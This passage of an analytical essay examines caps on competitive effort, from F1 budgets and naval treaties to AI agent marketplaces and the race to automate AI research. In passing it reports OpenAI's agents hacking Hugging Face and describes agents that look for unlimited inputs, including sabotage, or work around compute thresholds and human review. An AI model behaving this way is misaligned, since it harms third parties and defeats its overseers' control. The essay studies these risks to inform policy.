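Compliance has been good since then. The FIA found nine teams fully compliant for 2024, and the tenth had made a minor procedural error without overspending. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) allow a dedicated cap administration to monitor teams continuously, demand information and open investigations. Enforcement is also much easier with ten teams that all need the FIA's permission to race than it would be with thousands of firms.

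It is less clear whether the cap has made racing closer. Barretto, who writes for Formula 1's own website, reports that everyone involved considers the cap a success. But Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, so similar budgets don't guarantee similar results.

### Where the effort goes

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 500,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 300,000. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:10:7 and the US Navy 10:10:5, and they settled on 10:10:6. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, but the rivalry moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

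According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty limited each cruiser, destroyer or submarine to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build, so a navy could add 100,000 tons by building ten cruisers. The powers met again in 1927 and 1930 to close such gaps, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to more kinds of ship. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

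R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* concludes that the treaty favoured the country willing to abandon it, because the others had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But Krepon points out that US building plans in 1936 didn't aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942, so the US could have built more without breaking the treaty. Henry Stimson, who led the US delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the lack of ships. He had an interest in defending his own treaty, but the building plans support his account.

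Cigarette makers also found another outlet when the United States banned their television and radio commercials in 1971. Broadcasts had carried about 70 percent of the industry's advertising messages. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) finds that spending shifted to print. Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2011) reports that total advertising spending fell sharply at first but exceeded its pre-ban level within five years.

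The ban may still have helped the companies for a while. If commercials mainly move smokers from one brand to another, the companies can all stop advertising at once without losing sales. A critic writing for the Cato Institute (1979) called the ban an example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes, and noted that anti-smoking advertisements had disappeared from television along with the commercials. The evidence on profits is mixed. Eckard (1991) found that profits rose significantly. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) examined how tobacco shares moved as the ban approached, and its results contradicted an earlier study of the same kind.

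In 2021, China banned companies from tutoring schoolchildren for profit in core subjects, but entrance exams still ranked pupils for university places. Parents who could afford private tutors still had a reason to hire them, and inspectors have a harder time finding private tutors than a chain of tutoring centres. To reduce the pressure on families, a government would also have to make the exam less decisive or increase the number of good university places.

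### Slowing a race

In the trading race described earlier, a seller hurries to cancel an outdated offer while buyers hurry to accept it. A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX, for example, uses a delay of 350 millionths of a second. If an exchange delays buyers and sellers equally, the fastest trader still wins. To protect the seller, the exchange has to exempt cancellations from the delay or update the seller's price itself.

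Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and trades them all at one price. If shares on offer at £10.00 are suddenly worth £10.05, several buyers can send orders before the auction closes. They have to compete on price, which pushes their bids towards £10.05 and leaves little profit for the fastest.

Speed still matters just before the auction closes. If one trader is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another, there is a window of that length shortly before the close when only the faster trader can react to news in time. That window is one thousandth of the interval, so the advantage matters about a thousandth as often. An exchange can easily enforce this rule because it runs the clock and accepts no orders after closing time. But traders may move to another exchange, and they can still spend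 money on predicting news instead of reacting to it.

The same design could work for purchasing agents. If a marketplace collects bids for an hour and opens them together, an agent gains almost nothing by answering in a millisecond. The marketplace's operator doesn't need to know whether any agent is a maximizer.

### Who may set a limit

A cap that works in practice may still be illegal. In its 1976 *Buckley Decision*, the US Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to election campaigns but struck down limits on total campaign spending, independent spending and candidates' use of their own money. Supporters had argued that spending limits would equalize candidates' resources. According to a summary by the FEC, the US election regulator, the Court replied that spending must vary with the size and intensity of a candidate's support.

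The resulting system limits one source of money but not the contest. If each donor may give up to $1,000, a campaign needs at least 1,000 donors to raise $1 million, and it has a reason to look for another 1,000 if its opponent reaches $2 million. A rich candidate can pay for the campaign personally instead.

Firms face a different obstacle, since competition law treats many agreements between rivals as collusion. The European Union's founding treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. Two AI companies that privately agreed to spend less on computing could fall under this ban, whatever their motive. American sports leagues can cap salaries largely because they negotiate the caps with players' unions, and US law gives such bargaining some protection. A company that wants a truce takes less legal risk if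 it asks a regulator or platform to set a rule for everyone.

Governments can also restrain competition. In 2025 and 2026, China campaigned against what it calls "involution", competition that exhausts everyone without moving anyone ahead, in industries such as electric cars, solar panels and food delivery. Much of the campaign was about price wars, which save customers money, unlike a race in which two traders both buy faster cables and neither gains an advantage. A limit on price cuts can keep suppliers solvent and prevent one firm from driving out the rest, but buyers pay higher prices as a result.

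The same goes for slow-learning pricing algorithms, which can earn firms more at their customers' expense. A regulator asked to approve a cap should therefore find out who benefited from the effort the cap removes.

### Taxing effort instead of capping it

Robert Frank prefers to make positional spending more expensive. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, list the rates he proposed in 1999. They start at 20 percent on the first $40,000 of taxable consumption and reach 70 percent between $500,000 and $1 million. Someone in that band who buys a $100,000 car would pay another $70,000 in tax. Frank called the revenue "money for nothing" because he thought the spending the tax discouraged had no lasting value.

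The lottery contest with a prize of 100 shows how a tax differs from a cap. If the government charges one unit of tax for every unit of effort, each of two equal maximizers cuts its effort from 25 to 12.5. Each still spends 25 in total, half on effort and half on tax, and still wins half the time.

| Rule | Effort of each contestant | Each contestant nets | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|
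| None | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 percent tax on effort | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Cap of 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |

Both rules produce the same total gain, but it goes to the contestants under a cap and to the government under a tax, so rivals will usually lobby for the cap. The advantage of a tax is that someone with an unusually good reason to spend more can still do so. The National Basketball Association combines the two, with a salary cap that has many exceptions and a tax on the highest payrolls.

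A tax slows an AI agent only if money matters to it. An agent that maximizes profit would reduce its effort, and so would one with a fixed budget, since the budget would buy less. An agent told to win at any price would just pay the tax. The government also needs authority over every competitor, and no government can tax two rival states.

McClure and Lee object that Frank considers luxury spending at a single moment and overlooks its later effects. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909, when mostly wealthy people bought it. By 1924, the price was about $260 and nearly half of American households owned one. In their view, rich customers paid for the experiments that later made cars cheap, and a tax on luxuries would have discouraged those experiments.

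Frank had answered a similar criticism in 2006. He argued that the tax would shift spending from consumption to investment, leaving more money for research and eventually allowing more consumption too. McClure and Lee reply that money doesn't move between the two so easily, because makers of machinery and materials learn what to develop from the products that consumers buy.

The objection is strong for goods that producers can learn to make cheaply, but much weaker for goods in fixed supply, such as the best view in town. McClure and Lee also ask what would have happened if governments had put a crippling tax on the first mobile phones. Frank's tax would fall on a person's total consumption, not on phones in particular, but at 70 percent it would still have reduced demand from the richest early buyers.

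### Whether caps protect whoever is ahead

A newcomer often has to spend heavily to become known, so a cap can help established competitors. The cigarette ban provides some evidence. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that smokers became significantly more likely to stay with the same brand after the ban. But they also became more sensitive to price, which would help a newcomer with a cheaper product. The 1999 study found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban.

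Campaign spending limits in Brazil had the opposite effect. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) studied a reform that set limits for mayoral elections. The formula for the limits had a sharp break, so they could compare otherwise similar places with stricter and looser limits. Where limits were stricter, fewer mayors won re-election and more candidates ran, and those candidates were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. This is better evidence than a comparison of an industry before and after a ban, because other things may have changed over the same period.

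The two cases differ in who needed the restricted resource. A limit on money hurts incumbents more if they raise more than challengers, while a ban on advertising hurts a new brand more if it can become known only through advertising. An organizer can also give newcomers a higher limit. Formula 1 capped spending on engine development at $95 million a year but allowed new manufacturers an extra $10 million in each of the first two years and $5 million in the third.

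The equivalent for AI agents would be a marketplace limit on how many messages a seller's agents may send. An established seller with thousands of regular customers would hardly notice the limit, but a new seller might never find its first hundred. The marketplace could give sellers a larger allowance in their first year, though it would then have to stop old sellers from registering again as new ones.

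### What an organizer can count

Several inputs to a contest between AI agents are fairly easy to count, but each limit leaves competitors another way to get ahead.

| What the rule limits | Who could count it | Where effort could move |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | A marketplace that verifies its users | More capable agents, or agents under other firms' names |
| Actions per minute | The platform where the agents act | Better choice of actions |
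| Spending | Auditors | Cheap methods, including spam |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and data centres | More efficient models |

An outsider can't measure how hard an agent is trying. If two agents both stop at a cap of 10 units, one may be satisfied and the other may be waiting for the cap to rise. The outsider can't tell them apart from their records, which look the same, or from their instructions, since models may not follow a bounded instruction. An organizer that limits inputs doesn't have to tell them apart as long as the cap holds. But the second agent will keep looking for inputs that nobody has limited, including sabotage, so the organizer also needs rules against interference.

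A platform can enforce such rules by immediately blocking an account. Two competing states have no comparable authority over them, and critics doubt that arms control can take its place. The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's size isn't a reliable measure of what it can do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) likewise argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons to count and cap. It says the real competition is over computing power, chip factories and talent. Yet computing power and chip factories are easier to observe than a model's abilities, and tonnage was also only a rough measure of a navy's strength.

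*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what two states could verify. In its test case, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run (the process that builds a model) that uses more than a set amount of computation. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide completely. But the records that would prove compliance could also reveal a laboratory's methods or a state's military work. If a state withholds them to protect those secrets, the other side becomes more suspicious and asks for more access.

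Daley also expects developers to shift their effort to ways around the threshold. A developer could split a run across companies or countries, use more efficient methods, or give a finished model more computing time to work on each answer. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a run at the same threshold would achieve what once took a run eight times as large, so the parties would need to keep lowering the threshold.

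Timing matters even more here than in Formula 1, because punishment can't undo the advantage if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or loss of market access.

How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

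Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also draws on arms control but wants an international body to ban large training runs outright. Daley's agreement would be less strict, since both sides could continue as long as they declared their runs. Even so, he thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expects a permanent lead has little reason to warn its rival and would have even less reason to accept a cap.

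## Applying the tests to the race to automate AI research

AI companies are competing to build agents that do AI research and so help build the next generation of models. This is probably the hardest case for a limited agent. The work produces better research agents, so a company that stops at "good enough" may fall behind in the tool it needs to catch up. Some people also expect that a lead could become permanent, and Daley thinks a cap is least plausible in that situation.

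### How much research agents already do

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

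By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic measures automation on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 percent of cases, but wasn't fully autonomous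 in any part that Anthropic measured.

Neither company's figure shows how much faster research is going. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a day to OpenAI's count. Both companies are also measuring themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

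### Why demand may have no ceiling

A company would want more research agents even if it had no rivals, because each improvement can speed up the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this feedback loop. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, and more capable models then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens when

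(progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained from abler models) × (ability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

Each term compares percentage changes. The paper's estimates are about 1 for the first term and about 6.5 for the third, with ability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

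The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive after the index had risen by 16 points. That works out at 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. At 9 percent, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. Follow-on gains would stop shrinking at the threshold, but at 0.56 a 10 percent improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 5.6 percent, then 3.1 percent and so on, adding up to about 23 percent.

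This calculation is very rough, and the return per point has probably been rising. Shortages of computing power or data could still weaken the loop, and agents may run out of easy improvements. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for these obstacles isn't overwhelming and a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Competing with rivals gives companies a separate reason to want more agents. Some gains from research don't depend on rivals. For example, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had one of its models cut the cost of serving its customers by 20 percent, which reduces OpenAI's bills whatever its rivals do. But if a better model sells because it comes out first, part of the gain is business that a competitor would have had. Nobody seems to have measured how large this positional share is for research agents. A company in a race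 that gives up some progress for safety might also lose customers, a risk that a monopolist wouldn't face.

The feedback loop also affects how much advantage a lead gives. If models improve by 10 percent a month and a follower trails by two months, the leader's model is 21 percent better. If progress speeds up to 20 percent a month, the same two-month lead makes it 44 percent better. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power. So far the contest looks less decisive, since the median lead has lasted only about seven weeks, but past leads are a poor guide to what would happen if the loop passed the threshold.

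### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

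A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

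*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and *e* = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the runner-up could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster, so the runner-up doesn't try. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

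The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 2, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

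Knowing about capabilities also tends to raise the risk, and it is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. This is a reason for AI companies not to publish more about their progress, though OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend it. However, public tests already show roughly where each company stands, and regulators can't enforce a limit without information. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

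The model shows the difference between a private and a shared limit. When the five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, each wins 20 percent of the time and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If one team insists on full safety while the others carry on as before, its chance of winning drops to 3 percent and the risk of disaster only falls to 58 percent. If all five insist on full safety, each still wins 20 percent of the time and there is no disaster.

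These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single race with one winner, that safety always slows a team down, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A real company may lose customers if its model is unreliable, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developers who ignore safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous shared disaster won't deter competitors if coming second is bad enough. If a developer expects its rival to go ahead anyway, and the danger is the same whoever goes first, holding back doesn't protect it.

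Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. In the example with five teams that know nobody's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to examine an agreement to share the winner's gains, which would make losing less bad.

### Whether companies slow down alone

AI companies say competition makes it hard to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would just change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort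 to develop ways of controlling the pace of this automation. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Even so, both companies have slowed some of their work without waiting for the others. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, OpenAI also restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

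OpenAI's figures show that in the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent on Astra-class models but rose by 17 percent on other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions slowed the Astra-class models, but most of the computing power taken from them moved to other models, much as navies turned to cruisers when a treaty limited their battleships.

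Anthropic's delay was longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety-related work, and that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

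Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company kept releasing new products. But Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in its prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

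Competition evidently doesn't rule out every pause, but these pauses lasted weeks, left other research running, and ended when the company decided it was satisfied. A six-week delay is slightly shorter than the median lead, which fits the model's prediction that a leader can be about as careful as its lead allows, although a couple of pauses are far too few to test that prediction.

### Whether a shared limit could work

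Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for a slower pace, and that the four largest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. About two months later, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

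More specific proposals followed on November 30. Amodei suggested that US law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety and security work. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

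A waiting period directly limits the feedback loop. With a 60-day wait, at most about six generations of models a year could each help build the next, however fast the research went. With a 90-day wait, the maximum would be four. The companies could still compete to sell their current models, and a company one month behind would stay roughly one month behind.

The policy institute IFP proposes thresholds for particularly risky kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move its resources to safety work or to new uses of existing models. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that where those resources go matters, because a company will use the computing power that a rule frees up for something else.

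| Proposed limit | What inspectors would need to know | Where effort could move |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | When training ended and what the model has done since | Older models, or research described as safety work |
| Ceiling on ability relative to people | How capable the model is | Abilities that the tests leave out |
| Thresholds for risky research | What the agents are working on | Research just below a threshold |

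Of these, the wait is probably the easiest to check, since it involves dates and usage records rather than a judgement about intelligence. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. They could check the records during the waiting period, before a forbidden use of the model produced a successor.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can absorb the cost of Amodei's plan while makers of small specialised models can't. This is a good objection to audits with a high fixed cost, but it is weaker against a waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models, because most small companies don't build them.

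Rivalry between states makes governments less willing to restrain their own companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, even on grounds of national self-interest, there are severe problems with the view that a country should avoid slowing its own AI development and try to slow its competitors'. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If each 60-day wait delayed US companies by the full 60 days, and they trained two generations a year while Chinese companies didn't wait at all, a six-month lead would last about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

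### Limited tasks in an unlimited race

As in other markets, a company in this race can have an unlimited goal and still give each agent a limited task. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and many agents taking on "bounded pieces" of it. OpenAI's data support this description, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its research agents wrote.

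A company might ask an agent to "test whether this change reduces errors at three model sizes, using no more than 1,000 hours of computing time". The agent can finish this task, and the company can then assign another. Unlike the limit of 10 in the lottery contest, the limit on each task doesn't cap the company's total effort, so it needn't put the company at a disadvantage.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI companies will soon have automated workforces of hundreds of thousands whose only objective is to make themselves smarter. That may be the company's goal, but it isn't necessarily each agent's.

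The arrangement's weak point is the people who assign and check the tasks. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its software checked every action, but only about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person, according to Mint. The Next Web reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 choosing the tasks and checking the results. If agents do the other 80 days' work in eight, the project takes 28 days. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't bring it below 20 days. A rival that let agents choose and check their own tasks might need only ten days. Competition therefore puts pressure mainly on human control of the work, and much less on the limits of individual tasks.

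An automated researcher that sets its own questions, like the one OpenAI is aiming for, would remove much of this human work. It would also need a standing goal for choosing questions, and a goal like "keep us ahead of our rivals" can never be completed. The company could instead give it a list of permitted topics and a month's computing budget, then have people review the results before renewing either.

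If the review added two days to each 28-day project, the company would fall about three and a half weeks behind an otherwise identical rival over a year, which is half the median lead. Over two years it would fall the full seven weeks behind, unless the reviews caught mistakes that would have delayed it longer.
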